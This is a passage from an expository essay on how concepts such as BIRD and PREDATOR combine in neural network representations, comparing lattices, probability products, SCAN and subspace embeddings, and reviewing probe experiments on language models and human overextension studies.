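(Xiong also gives a graded version, in which each concept has a score on each attribute, and "and" takes the lower of the two concepts' scores. That seems to be the wrong way round. If BIRD scores 1 for feathers and 0 for hunting, and PREDATOR scores 0 and 1, the lower scores are 0 and 0, although a predatory bird has both attributes.)

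The lattice may have no counterpart to "not". The non-birds in the example are the shark and the cow, but they share no attribute on the list, so the smallest concept that covers them also covers the pigeon. Mathematicians use a weaker notion of complement, which requires only that combining it with BIRD by "and" gives the lowest concept in the lattice and combining it with BIRD by "or" gives the highest. Even this weaker complement may not exist. Suppose the two attributes are feathers and talons, and only the owl has talons. There are then three concepts, ANIMAL, BIRD and BIRD OF PREY, each containing the next. Combining BIRD with BIRD OF PREY by "or" gives BIRD, not ANIMAL, and combining BIRD with ANIMAL by "and" gives BIRD, not BIRD OF PREY, so BIRD has no complement. Adding "lacks feathers" as an attribute would supply one, but nobody can list the absence of every possible combination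 of attributes.

Intersections of half-spaces are convex, meaning that any point between two members is also a member, but unions of half-spaces usually aren't convex. Suppose a positive first score means "bird" and a positive second score means "predator". If a pigeon scores (1, −3) and a shark scores (−3, 1), both belong to the union, "bird or predator". The point halfway between them is (−1, −1), which is neither.

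A tester can avoid all this by allowing any region built from half-spaces with true intersections, unions and complements. These regions are ordinary sets, so all five laws hold. But the laws hold even for random half-spaces, whatever the network is like. A tester still has to check whether the region computed for BIRD AND PREDATOR matches what the network does with predatory birds.

### Multiplying and averaging probabilities

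A probability distribution usually spreads over the whole space, so two of them nearly always overlap. Du, Li and Mordatch (2020), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Energy Based Models*, combine concepts by combining distributions. They represent a concept by an energy function E, which is low for good examples, with

p(x | c) proportional to e^(−E(x | c))

"And" adds the energies, which multiplies the probabilities. "Or" averages the probabilities. For "not", they divide by the probability of the unwanted concept, raised to a power α that controls how strongly to avoid it:

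p(x | PREDATOR, not BIRD) proportional to p(x | PREDATOR) / p(x | BIRD)^α

Here are invented probabilities for five animals, with α = 0.5:

| Animal | BIRD | PREDATOR | BIRD and PREDATOR | BIRD or PREDATOR | PREDATOR, not BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigeon | 40% | 1% | 3% | 20.5% | 0.3% |
| Robin | 40% | 9% | 31% | 24.5% | 2% |
| Owl | 18% | 40% | 62% | 29% | 15% |
| Shark | 1% | 49% | 4% | 25% | 80% |
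| Cow | 1% | 1% | 0.1% | 1% | 2% |

For the owl, "and" gives 0.18 × 0.40 = 0.072. The five products add up to 0.117, so the owl's share is 62%. "Or" gives the average of 0.18 and 0.40, which is 0.29. For "not", the owl gets 0.40/√0.18, or 0.94, out of a total of 6.10. Its share is still 15%, because dividing makes birds less likely but doesn't rule them out. A stricter "not" multiplies by the probability that the animal isn't a bird, as in Oskin's formula A × (1 − B), where A and B are degrees of membership between 0 and 1. If owls are certainly birds, this formula gives them a score of zero.

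The robin gets a surprisingly large share under "and" for such a weak predator, because multiplying the two distributions counts how common each animal is twice. Suppose the animals are 20% robins, 9% owls, 20% pigeons, 11% sharks and 40% cows. If being a bird and being a predator are independent for any given animal, Bayes' rule requires dividing each product by the animal's overall frequency p(x). This raises the owl's share to 77% and lowers the robin's to 17%. *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models* (2022) keeps p(x) in its formula for "not" for a similar reason. Leaving out p(x) is harmless only when all the candidates are about equally common.

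Energies alone don't determine "or". Lowering every energy for PREDATOR by 3 changes neither that concept's distribution nor the result of "and", because the constant cancels out. But if one computes "or" by averaging the unscaled values, PREDATOR counts about 20 times as much as before. Du, Li and Mordatch assumed that the scaling constants were equal, and their estimates of them were similar.

They tested the operations on computer-drawn scenes, with one model for an object's position and another for its colour. Each model alone got its attribute right at least 98% of the time. When the two were combined with "and", the position was right in 80% of images and the colour in 81%. When two positions were combined with "or", 43% of images had the object at one and 41% at the other. Asking for a position but not a particular colour reduced that colour from 20% of images to 10%, so "not" again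 made the unwanted colour rarer without excluding it.

Samples from a combined concept can also be poor because of the sampling method. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps, learn at each noise level which way to move a point to make it more probable. Earlier systems combined two concepts by adding these movements at every step. Du, Durkan and colleagues (2023), in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle*, showed that this doesn't sample from the product, because blurring two distributions and then multiplying them gives a different result from multiplying them first. For example, if two concepts have no members in common, their product is zero everywhere, but their blurred versions overlap, so the product of those isn't zero. Extra sampling steps at each noise level gave much better combinations from the same models. A tester who gets bad samples of BIRD AND PREDATOR should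 therefore try another sampler before concluding that the concepts are at fault.

The product of two Gaussian clouds is always another Gaussian cloud, which makes them convenient. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) multiplies clouds to generate images of unfamiliar combinations. But the product is a Gaussian cloud even when nothing fits both concepts. Suppose that, along one dimension, BIRD is centred at 0 and FISH at 4, both with a variance of 1. Their product is a cloud centred at 2, narrower than either, where there may be no animals at all. The poor overlap shows in the product's total before rescaling, which is only about 2% of what it would be if the two centres coincided. Averaging the two clouds gives two humps, which aren't a Gaussian, and dividing by a cloud gives a function that grows without limit.

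Products also fail when a concept is repeated. BIRD AND BIRD squares every probability, which cuts the owl's share from 18% to 9% and raises the pigeon's and the robin's to 45% each. This is the same sharpening as γ = 2 in the experiments on the colours of strawberries. Combining two concepts that largely repeat each other will therefore give samples that are too typical.

### SCAN: fixing some factors and freeing the rest

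The definition of a concept in Higgins, Sonnerat and colleagues (2017), in *SCAN*, covers sampling, invariance and combination at once. It starts from K separate factors that describe a scene, such as the colour of the walls or the identity of an object. A concept lists the factors that matter to it and gives a distribution for each:

C = {(k, pₖ) for every k in S}

where S is the set of relevant factors. All other factors keep their usual broad distributions. Suppose the factors for animals were covering, diet, size and habitat. BIRD might fix the covering as feathers and leave the rest free, while PREDATOR might fix the diet as meat.

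To sample BIRD, the system gives each example feathers and picks its diet, size and habitat at random, since these aren't part of the concept. The examples are therefore valid and varied. BIRD AND PREDATOR is the union of the two lists of conditions, so feathers and a meat diet are fixed and the rest is free. The union of the conditions gives the intersection of the extensions, as in the lattice.

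SCAN's other two operators are easy to confuse with "or" and "not". IN COMMON keeps the conditions that two concepts share, as generalisation in the lattice does, so "blueberry" IN COMMON "bluebell" gives the concept of being small and blue. IGNORE drops a condition without reversing it, so PREDATORY BIRD IGNORE PREDATOR gives BIRD, which still includes owls. The definition has no way to express "a bird or a predator" or "a bird but not a predator".

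Higgins and colleagues built a system on this definition. One network learned the factors from unlabelled images of a room containing one object. A second network learned from ten images per concept which factors each word fixed. If the images for "cyan wall" differed in everything except the wall, this network learned to leave everything else free. As the examples became more diverse, the number of internal variables the concept fixed fell from six to two.

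The system produced correct images for 79% of new concepts, whether it received the words for them directly or built them with the operators. A version with a different training objective was slightly more accurate on words, at 81%, but its images were far less varied because it kept each irrelevant factor at one value. Comparing the two on accuracy alone would therefore have favored the worse model. The operators were small trained networks. Versions that used a fixed formula, such as a weighted sum, reached only 54%.

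The definition needs factors that vary independently, and animals' traits don't. For example, choosing a bird's size and habitat separately could produce an ostrich-sized bird that nests in a hedge. Strictly, "and" applies only to concepts that share no relevant factor, so it doesn't cover RED AND BLUE, or BIRD AND PREDATOR if claws are relevant to both. An ordinary language model also doesn't come with a list of separate factors, so a tester would have to find them first.

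### Which laws survive

| Object | Operations that give the same kind of object | Distribution | Excluded middle | Double negation | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any sets of points | and, or, not | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manifolds | None reliably | Yes, as sets | Yes, as sets | Yes, as sets | Yes |
| Intersections of half-spaces | and | Yes, as sets | Yes, as sets | Yes, as sets | Yes |
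| Subspaces | and, or, not | No | Yes, but most points are in neither | Yes | Yes |
| Conceptors | and, or, not | No | No | Yes | No |
| Concept lattices | and, or | Not always | May have no "not" | May have no "not" | Yes |
| Degrees of membership (A × B, 1 − A) | and, or, not | No | No | Yes | No |
| Products and averages of probabilities | and, or | Yes, before rescaling | No | Only if α = 1 | No |
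| SCAN's lists of factors | and, if no factor is in both lists | Has no "or" | Has no "not" | Has no "not" | Not defined |

De Morgan's law holds for sets, subspaces, conceptors and degrees of membership, but not for probabilities. Only regions satisfy all five laws, though the regions for "or" and "not" may have awkward shapes. The other objects are still useful for single operations. For instance, multiplying probabilities is a good way to sample predatory birds, even though it handles "not" badly.

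"Not" is hard to use with almost any object because it excludes too little. "Not a bird" applies to sharks, hammers and nearly every random point in latent space. Du, Li and Mordatch found that negation without a second concept leads an image model to produce chaotic textures, which satisfy the request only in that they lack the negated concept. They argue that "not" needs a second concept to be useful. For example, the opposite of "alive" may be "dead", but it isn't "inanimate".

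The standard method of negating one vector by another expresses "A NOT B" rather than plain "NOT B", as *"Not not bad" is not "bad"* (2013) points out. The method removes from A whatever part of it lies along B. Widdows and colleagues give the example of someone looking for clothing who searches for "suit" NOT "lawsuit". In one study they describe, synonyms and neighbours of the unwanted word appeared up to 76% less often with this method than with ordinary Boolean search.

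For BIRD, the tester can choose a contrast class, such as ANIMAL, and define "not a bird" as the part of R(ANIMAL) outside R(BIRD). Within that class the complement obeys the usual laws again, and it covers sharks and cows instead of nearly everything. The tester learns more from a correct answer when the class is narrower. Almost any word is a correct answer to "name something that isn't a bird", but "name a flying animal with a backbone that isn't a bird" has few correct answers besides bats. In Du, Li and Mordatch's scenes, where the contrast class was a short list of colours, ruling out four of them produced the fifth in 98% of images.

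## Measuring how concepts combine in trained models and in people

A tester who wants to know whether a network combines BIRD and PREDATOR can estimate the two concepts separately, calculate what their combination should be, and compare this prediction with what the network represents for "bird of prey". The test needs four groups of animals: birds of prey, harmless birds such as pigeons, other predators such as sharks, and animals such as cows that are neither. One version goes as follows:

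1. Train a probe for BIRD to separate harmless birds from cows and the like.
2. Train a probe for PREDATOR to separate sharks and the like from the same cows.
3. Combine the two. If the concepts are half-spaces, "and" accepts whatever passes both thresholds.
4. Train a third probe to separate half the birds of prey from animals in the other three groups.
5. Compare the combination with the third probe on animals that no probe has seen, including the other birds of prey.

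The first two probes are trained without any birds of prey, so the combination can't succeed by memorising owls. Sharks are also left out of the first step because, if all the birds in training were harmless and many of the non-birds were predators, the bird probe could learn harmlessness as a sign of being a bird. The choice of training examples, rather than anything in the network, would then make the probe classify owls as non-birds.

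Overall accuracy is a poor measure here. With ten test animals in each group, a probe that ignores PREDATOR and accepts every bird classifies 30 of the 40 correctly, and so does a probe that rejects everything. The tester should report accuracy for each group separately. Repeating the procedure with a rarer combination, such as birds that live in burrows, would also be useful.

Adding the two words' vectors is a useful baseline. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) tested this on models that turn a phrase into a single vector. The sum of "red" and "ball" was almost as similar to "red ball" as "red-colored ball" was, and more similar than either word alone. But the sum is a single point, which doesn't determine which objects count as red balls. It might be just as similar to "red things or balls".

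### The lattice experiments

Under the lattice hypothesis, a concept is an intersection of half-spaces. Xiong tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, using WordNet nouns from five domains as the concepts. Each concept's vector was an average of final activations over its synonyms, so the average for GERMAN SHEPHERD included "alsatian". GPT-4o listed attributes for each domain, such as "can fly" and "lays eggs", and labelled every concept as having or lacking each one. For each attribute, Xiong then found the direction that best separated the concepts with it from those without it, and put the threshold halfway between the two groups' averages.

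The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases found. Each range covers the three models. The baseline uses simple averages instead of the fitted directions.

| Domain | Concepts | Attributes | Has the attribute? | Baseline | Does one concept include the other? | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 7,342 | 100 | 82–83% | 50–64% | 72–77% | 63–67% |
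| Plants | 7,704 | 145 | 82–83% | 51–63% | 57–71% | 61–64% |
| Food | 2,506 | 184 | 78–80% | 51–68% | 62–76% | 51–56% |
| Events | 1,009 | 60 | 70–72% | 52–64% | 62–68% | 55–59% |
| Cognition | 2,802 | 107 | 74–75% | 56–68% | 61–70% | 53–57% |

Random directions scored 45–50% on attributes and at most 51% on inclusion. The fitted directions beat the baseline in every case except inclusion among plants in Mistral. Among Llama 3 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, larger models did slightly better on animals, plants and food and much better on the two abstract domains.

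This is decent evidence that attributes have directions, but GPT-4o supplied the labels that were treated as correct. The first test therefore measures how well three small models agree with a larger one, and an error that all four learned from similar training text would count as a success. This risk is fairly low for birds, because anyone can look up whether a species lays eggs. It is higher for "hunts", since GPT-4o had to decide whether a robin hunts. The inclusion test uses WordNet as an independent standard, although its directions still come from GPT-4o's labels. Having people label a few hundred random cases would show how serious the problem is.

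To test combination, which neither test covers, Xiong took 200 pairs of concepts from each domain and ranked candidates for "A and B" and "A or B". The right answer for "and" was the pair's lowest shared descendant in WordNet, and for "or" it was their closest shared ancestor. Xiong's operations ranked the right answers higher than did either random scoring or a method that looked for concepts similar to the average of A and B.

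The choice of pairs weakens this result. Every pair had to share a descendant, but WordNet is very nearly a tree. Its 7,342 animal concepts have 7,473 links to a parent, only 132 more than a tree of that size would have. In a tree, two concepts share a descendant only if one contains the other, as ANIMAL contains BIRD. Unless Xiong excluded such pairs, they probably make up most of the sample. They are easy to combine, since "ANIMAL and BIRD" is just BIRD. BIRD and PREDATOR are harder to combine because they overlap without either containing the other.

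Xiong's published examples have the opposite problem, since the concepts in each pair share almost no members. For "horse and zebra", the ten best candidates are horse, pony, stallion, mare and six more words for horses. For "sparrow and robin", they include both birds, along with warblers and finches. No bird is both a sparrow and a robin, so a correct "and" would return nothing. Xiong describes such lists as refined intersections, but they are lists of similar things. The examples for "or" are more convincing. "Dog or wolf" gives canine, mammal and predator, among others.

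### Two versions of "and"

There is also a problem with how Xiong scored "and". The ranking used the graded rule mentioned earlier, which takes the lower of two concepts' scores on each attribute, and not the paper's own definition, which pools their attributes. Here are invented scores on three attributes, scaled as in the paper so that each row has length 1:

| Concept | Feathers | Hunting | Moving about |
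|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| PREDATOR | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| BIRD OF PREY | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ANIMAL | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Taking the lower scores of BIRD and PREDATOR gives (0, 0, 0.71), which describes something that moves about and has no particular tendency to have feathers or hunt. Pooling the attributes corresponds to taking the higher scores, which gives (0.71, 0.71, 0.71). To compare a candidate with the result, Xiong first measures how far one concept A is included in another, B:

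inclusion(A in B) = Σ φ(bₘ) · σ(aₘ) / Σ φ(bₘ)

where aₘ and bₘ are their scores on attribute m, φ(x) = log(1 + eˣ) and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Attributes that B has strongly therefore count for more. The final score is the harmonic mean of the inclusion in both directions.

| Candidate for BIRD AND PREDATOR | Using the lower scores | Using the higher scores |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD OF PREY | 0.596 | 0.655 |
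| BIRD | 0.592 | 0.640 |
| ANIMAL | 0.592 | 0.620 |

BIRD OF PREY is clearly the best match when the combination uses the higher scores, but only barely when it uses the lower ones, and then only because the formula gives some weight even to attributes with a score of 0. Rescaling the lower-score combination to length 1 makes it identical to ANIMAL, which then becomes the best match. Xiong uses the higher scores for "or", so BIRD OF PREY would also be the best match for BIRD OR PREDATOR, ahead of ANIMAL.

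The lower-score rule probably comes from fuzzy logic, where it makes sense. There the numbers measure how much an animal belongs to each concept, and an animal can't belong to BIRD AND PREDATOR more than it belongs to PREDATOR. Xiong's numbers instead describe the attributes of concepts, and a concept gets narrower as it gains attributes. So the ranking result for "and" is not evidence for or against the idea that these models combine concepts by intersection, because the rule that produced it wasn't intersection. Someone could settle the matter fairly easily by rerunning the test with the higher scores, on pairs that overlap as BIRD and PREDATOR do.

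### Subspaces, and the trouble with "not"

Moreira and colleagues trained models to have the kind of structure that Xiong looked for in existing models. Their subspace embeddings represent each word or sentence as a subspace, and training adjusts the subspaces until the narrower ones lie inside the broader ones. After training on WordNet, the subspaces reproduced its noun hierarchy with an average precision of 98.6%, compared with 95.1% for ordinary vectors. This shows that subspaces can represent such a hierarchy, but it isn't evidence that a language model uses subspaces without being trained to.

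For sentences, Moreira and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models on about 550,000 pairs, labeled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. They then tested the models on 600 items with combinations that weren't in the training data. One premise described two children sitting on a red picnic blanket eating sandwiches. It entails "people are eating" but contradicts "people are eating and people are sitting directly on the grass". The scores give the chance that an entailed combination ranks above a contradicted one, so guessing gets 50%.

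| Representation | "A and B" | "A and not B" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vectors | 83–91% | 49–69% |
| Boxes | 90–92% | not possible |
| Subspaces | 95–97% | 90–96% |

The success with "not" is less of a surprise than it looks. The score for how far a premise lies inside a sentence's subspace runs from 0 to 1, and replacing the subspace with its orthogonal complement gives

inclusion(premise in not B) = 1 − inclusion(premise in B)

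Training pushes the inclusion in B towards 0 for contradictions. By the algebra, this also pushes the inclusion in "not B" towards 1, even though the model never sees a negated example.

To represent "and not" with ordinary vectors, Moreira and colleagues subtracted one sentence's vector from the other's, then gave the result to a classifier that had learned from unsubtracted vectors. The poor scores of 49–69% therefore show that subtraction is a bad way to represent "not". They are weak evidence of how a model represents the sentence "People are not sitting on the grass", because no model read such a sentence in this test. Moreira and colleagues do cite more direct evidence of trouble with negation, including a 2025 study by Kumail Alhamoud and colleagues, who concluded that models for matching images with text don't understand negation. But those models produce one vector for a whole caption,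 which is a different task from writing text.

For language models that write text, Xiong suggests that negating an attribute means crossing its threshold, but the experiments don't test this. A tester could read the activation at the end of "an animal that isn't a bird" and check whether it falls inside the region for ANIMAL and outside the region for BIRD. But the word "bird" will leave traces in the activation whatever the phrase means. Two other phrases would help separate the effect of the word from the meaning of the phrase. "An animal that eats birds" mentions birds without settling whether the animal is one, and "an animal that isn't a fish" has the same form as the original phrase but doesn't mention birds. If the BIRD probe gives "an animal that isn't a bird" a higher score than "an animal that isn't a fish", it is responding to the word "bird".

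### Learning "and" and "or" from examples

Models can also learn a new combined concept from labelled examples in a prompt, so a test need not rely on familiar phrases. *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2024) uses the invented word "bnik" for a series of numerical concepts. A prompt might say that Alice has bnik of the apples when she has 10 out of 15 but not when she has 3 out of 10. After twenty examples, the model had to classify a new case. Accuracy fell as the shortest formula for the concept got longer. For Qwen2-72B, it dropped from 90% with one operator, as in "less than 5", to 74% with five operators.

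People also find concepts with longer formulas harder to learn. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports that language models fit people's learning of logical rules at least as well as a Bayesian model that builds rules from logical parts. This similarity in behaviour leaves open whether the network itself has logical parts.

*Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) tested whether models could use a rule separately from whether they could state it. Each example in the prompts had seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high, and at most three or four of them mattered. An "and" rule required all of these to have suitable levels, an "or" rule required at least one, and an "m-of-K" rule required some minimum number, such as two out of three. Four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters were given 100 or 200 labelled examples, enough to rule out every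 other concept the test allowed. They then classified new cases and, separately, stated the rule.

| Rule | Accuracy on new cases | Accuracy when applying the stated rule |
|---|---|---|
| And | 72–83% | 52–63% |
| Or | 69–80% | 50–51% |
| m-of-K | 67–73% | 51–53% |

Guessing gets 50%. The models never identified exactly the right set of attributes. On average they listed about seven, which was nearly all of the attributes. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't reliably help.

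Telling the models which attributes and levels mattered raised the share of correct "and" and "or" rules to between 81% and 100%. That isn't much of an achievement, because the prompt already gave the kind of rule, so this information completed the answer. When Liu and colleagues added one wrong level to each attribute, performance usually fell, in one case from 100% to 16%. Perhaps the models couldn't check the information against the examples, or perhaps they used it without checking.

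These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the failure doesn't look permanent. After training on m-of-K rules, a model with only 7 billion parameters correctly stated 97% of new ones and classified 98% of new cases. It did about as well on "and" and "or" rules, which it hadn't been trained on.

Failing to state a rule is also weak evidence against having the concept, because people have the same trouble. The people who easily sorted Posner and Keele's dot patterns had no rule to state, and Hampton notes that people struggle to discover a rule such as "at least two out of three features" (an m-of-K rule). More seriously, the models may have classified cases correctly without using "and" or "or" at all. A new case that resembles many positive examples will often be positive, so a tester should compare the models with a simple program that copies the label of the nearest examples.

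### The pet fish and the lift

The combination criterion treats "bird and predator" as an overlap, but people often don't combine concepts in this way.

The classic example, from Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith in 1981, is PET FISH. A guppy is a very typical pet fish, but not a typical pet or a typical fish. If typicality combined by the fuzzy-logic rule of taking the lower of the two scores, a guppy could never be a better example of PET FISH than of PET. The case became a standard illustration of Fodor's objection that prototypes don't combine the way the parts of a thought must. Hampton (2017) gives "John loves Mary" as an example of such a thought.

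This puzzle concerns typicality, but Hampton found that people break the rules for membership as well.

| Item | Under a single concept | Under the combination | Most that set algebra allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift (elevator) | vehicle: 54% | machine that is also a vehicle: 82% | 54% |
| Desk lamp | furniture: 80% | household appliance that is not furniture: 74% | 20% |
| Mushroom | vegetable: 10%, fruit: 0% | fruit or vegetable: 50% | 10% |

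Overextension means accepting more items under "A and B" than under A. Separate groups answered the different questions about lifts and desk lamps, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But if the groups were alike, at least 28% of people would accept a lift as a machine that is also a vehicle while denying that it is a vehicle. Some items fit a combination better than they fit either of its parts. *From Quantum Cognition to Conceptuality Interpretation I* (2024) gives Hampton's example of mint, which people placed more firmly in "food and plant" than in either "food" or "plant". Items can also fit an "or" combination less well than they fit either part, as sunglasses do with "sportswear or sports equipment". Overextension also occurs beyond familiar words, when people sort ambiguous coloured letters and cartoon faces.

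Hampton's explanation is that people combine attributes instead of comparing sets. For PET FISH, they start with everything they associate with pets and with fish, then drop what doesn't fit, such as living in the ocean, being eaten with chips and being cuddly. An item can match the resulting prototype better than it matches the prototype for either pets or fish. Xiong's definition similarly pools attributes, but its lattice never drops any.

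So a failure of set algebra isn't by itself evidence that a model lacks a concept. By that standard, most people would lack VEHICLE and FURNITURE. A model that accepts a robin as "a bird that is also a predator" more readily than as "a predator" is making the kind of mistake people make about borderline cases. The failure is evidence against the theory that the model's concepts are regions and that it combines them by intersection. It also matters to anyone who wants to rely on the model for strict reasoning.

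People's violations mostly involve items whose membership is already in doubt, such as lifts and mushrooms. The desk lamp is a partial exception, since 80% of people call it furniture. Few people would call a pigeon a bird of prey or a shark a bird that hunts. If a model classified pigeons and sharks correctly on their own but often made these errors, it would be failing to combine the concepts, and we couldn't excuse the failure as humanlike. BIRD is useful for testing this because it has many clear cases.

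### Giving language models the human tests

No one seems to have published a rerun of Hampton's overextension experiments on language models, though it would be easy to do. The tester would ask "Is a lift a vehicle?" and "Is a lift a machine that is also a vehicle?" in separate conversations, with many wordings, and compare how often the model answers yes to each. Training data may include discussions of the famous items, so new borderline items would be better.

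The closest thing to a shared test in the literature on quantum probability measures something other than how concepts combine. In *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language*, Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT and Gemini a task that 81 people had done earlier. It asked "What is a good example of The Animal Acts?" four times, each with a different set of options. Each option combined one of two animals with one of two sounds, such as "the horse whinnies" or "the bear growls". The score for each set is the share of answers that count as +1 minus the share that count as −1. If the answers to all four sets came from a single ordinary probability distribution over animals and sounds, a certain sum of these scores could not exceed 2. People's answers gave 2.42. The models reached 4, the highest possible value, when the researchers guided them through the questions in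 conversation, and came closer to the human figure when they answered 81 times.

Aerts and colleagues interpret this as quantum structure in the way both people and models organise meaning, but the result has a simpler explanation, because knowing which noises animals make is enough to produce it. When the sounds on offer were growling and whinnying, 86% of people chose a tiger over a cat. When the sounds were snorting and meowing, only 23% did, because "the cat meows" was now available. The limit of 2 applies only if the choice of animal doesn't depend on which sounds are on offer. Anyone who always picks the most sensible sentence (the horse whinnies, the horse snorts, the tiger growls, the cat meows) scores exactly 4. The result shows that people and models choose the parts of a combination together rather than independently.

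Two other lines of work are closer to the pet fish example. In *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied attributes that appear or disappear when concepts combine. A peeled apple is white although apples usually aren't, and an apple on a toothpick is unstable although neither apples nor toothpicks are. Simply pooling the concepts' attributes would do badly on such cases, because it would give a plucked bird feathers. They collected about 12,300 examples, mostly from unusual phrases, and tested six models from 2024. The models, including OpenAI's o1, had trouble inventing phrases in which a given new attribute appears. When asked for an unstable kind of apple, for instance, they tended to add a word for something already unstable. The models did better when prompted to explore related concepts first.

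A fake bird isn't a bird, but it would be if adjectives and nouns always combined by intersection. *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (2024) asked models and people whether a fake concert is still a concert, and similar questions about other adjectives and nouns. The answer can depend on context. For example, if a political party disguises a fundraiser as a concert but hires a real band, many people will say it was a concert. The models gave reasonably humanlike answers even for pairs that were probably absent from their training text, but they didn't reproduce the full spread of human opinion.

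A model could answer such questions by analogy, for example by treating "counterfeit scarf" like "counterfeit watch". *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025) built a program that used only such analogies. The program did worse on new pairs than the best language model, which suggests that the language model was combining the meanings of the two words in some way. This evidence is indirect, because a better analogy program might close the gap.

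### Who ate whom

Even a model that passed all these tests might be unable to track which role each concept plays, as most thoughts require. Overlap, union and vector addition are symmetric, meaning that the order of the concepts doesn't change the result. "The owl ate the snake" and "the snake ate the owl" involve the same three concepts, so no symmetric operation on OWL, SNAKE and EAT can distinguish them. Roles also matter in Hampton's "John loves Mary", and in "bird predator" when it means something that hunts birds.

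One remedy is to give each role its own place. Suppose OWL is (1, 0) and SNAKE is (0, 1). Adding them gives (1, 1) whichever animal does the eating. If the first two numbers are reserved for the eater and the last two for the eaten, the owl's meal becomes (1, 0, 0, 1) and the snake's becomes (0, 1, 1, 0). More generally, one can multiply each concept's vector by a matrix for its role before adding:

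sentence = M(eater) · OWL + M(eaten) · SNAKE

This weakness comes from the tester's operations, and a network may not share it. Attention can mix words differently depending on their order, so the final activation can differ between the two sentences even though they contain the same words. To check whether that difference reflects who ate whom, a tester could train a probe to identify the eater from the final activation, then test it on sentences about other animals. Half the test sentences should have the form "the snake was eaten by the owl", because a probe that has learned only that the eater comes first will wrongly name the snake.

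## Testing whether the model uses the concept

If a probe can decode who ate whom from a network's final activation, the information is there, but the network may not use it. The same is true of a probe for BIRD. One of Fodor's conditions was that concepts have causes and effects in the mind. A tester who accepts this condition has to show that changing the network's representation of BIRD changes what the network does.

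Suppose two numbers in an activation are both high for birds, and the next layer multiplies the second by zero. A probe can read BIRD from either number, but only a change to the first can affect the output.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) shows how large the gap can be between what a probe detects and what the model uses. It broke down the direction of a probe that separates true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B into features from a sparse autoencoder. It then ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe's direction and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answers were to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only on their match to the probe and 1% for random features.

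*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could recover the count from the objects' activations, but replacing those activations didn't affect the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the objects' activations changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count. So a weak probe result isn't good evidence that a network doesn't use a concept.

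### Four tests for image models

Lovering and Pavlick wrote four "unit tests", a programmer's term for small automatic checks. The tests need a system with four functions:

| Function | What it does |
|---|---|
| encode | turns an image into an activation |
| predict | gives the activation a label |
| has_concept | reports whether an activation contains a given concept |
| ablate | removes a given concept from an activation |

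The first two do the system's ordinary work, and the other two exist only for testing.

The images showed groups of shapes in three layouts (horizontal, vertical and ring), with three kinds of shape (rectangle, oval and polygon) and two kinds of edge (clean and fuzzy). These eight atomic concepts combine into 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 classes, each with an invented name. A "dax", for example, has clean-edged ovals in a horizontal layout. Each class had 1,000 training images.

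Lovering and Pavlick tried five encoders. One had already learned from the labelled photographs in ImageNet, and two from the captioned pictures used for a system called CLIP. The other two learned only from the new images. For predict and has_concept, they trained linear classifiers on the encoders' outputs.

A group of 150 people also did the labelling task, with three examples of each class. The majority's label was right 63% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Many of the mistakes came from edges that were hard to tell apart, so this baseline partly measures how well people could distinguish the edges. It also applies only to the first of the four tests.

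| Test | What the system has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Change its label when the relevant feature of the image changes | Passed, with about 98% correct |
| Same type across tokens | Detect a concept in classes that the detector wasn't trained on | Passed, with about 75% correct in the harder version |
| Modular | Lose one concept while keeping the others readable | Largely passed |
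| Causal | Stop using a concept in its labels once the concept is gone | All five encoders failed |

The first test used images that differed in only one atomic concept. In a harder version, 99% of the training images in each class had a colour specific to that class. When the colours no longer matched the classes, the three pretrained encoders still got about 75% right, so they had learned more than the colours.

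The second test is a form of the invariance criterion. The researchers might train a layout detector on three classes of clean-edged ovals and then test it on fuzzy rectangles. The detector did better when trained on many classes than on one class per layout.

The last two tests use the same removal, but one measures has_concept and the other measures predict. After layout is removed, has_concept should be at chance on layout but still detect shape and edges, and this is roughly what happened. In the causal test, predict should no longer be able to tell a "dax" from a "slup", since they differ only in layout, but its accuracy on the removed concept stayed far above chance. Repeating the removal lowered accuracy on all the concepts, not just the removed one.

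Lovering and Pavlick suggest that predict relies on a different part of the activation from has_concept. The network might, for example, have one symbol for OVAL and another for the combination HORIZONTAL OVAL, with predict using only the second. They looked for signs that earlier layers build the combinations out of the atomic concepts. The atomic concepts became readable first, but the classifiers for atomic concepts and for combinations mostly made mistakes on different images until the final layer, so the evidence was inconclusive.

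The failure is also partly due to the classifiers. The researchers themselves trained `predict` on the encoder's output, so the result mainly shows that `predict` used directions other than the ones they removed. The encoder may still have built those directions from OVAL and HORIZONTAL.

### Why it is hard to remove a concept

To remove concepts, Lovering and Pavlick used iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear probe with weights w, and then removes from each activation v the part that lies along w:

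v′ = v − ((v · w) / (w · w)) w

The probe now gives every activation a score of 0. The method then trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats the process.

In the toy layer, the probe for BIRD had the weights (2, 0, −1). One round of INLP gives:

| Word | Before | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| robin | (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) | (0.22, 0.8, 0.44) |
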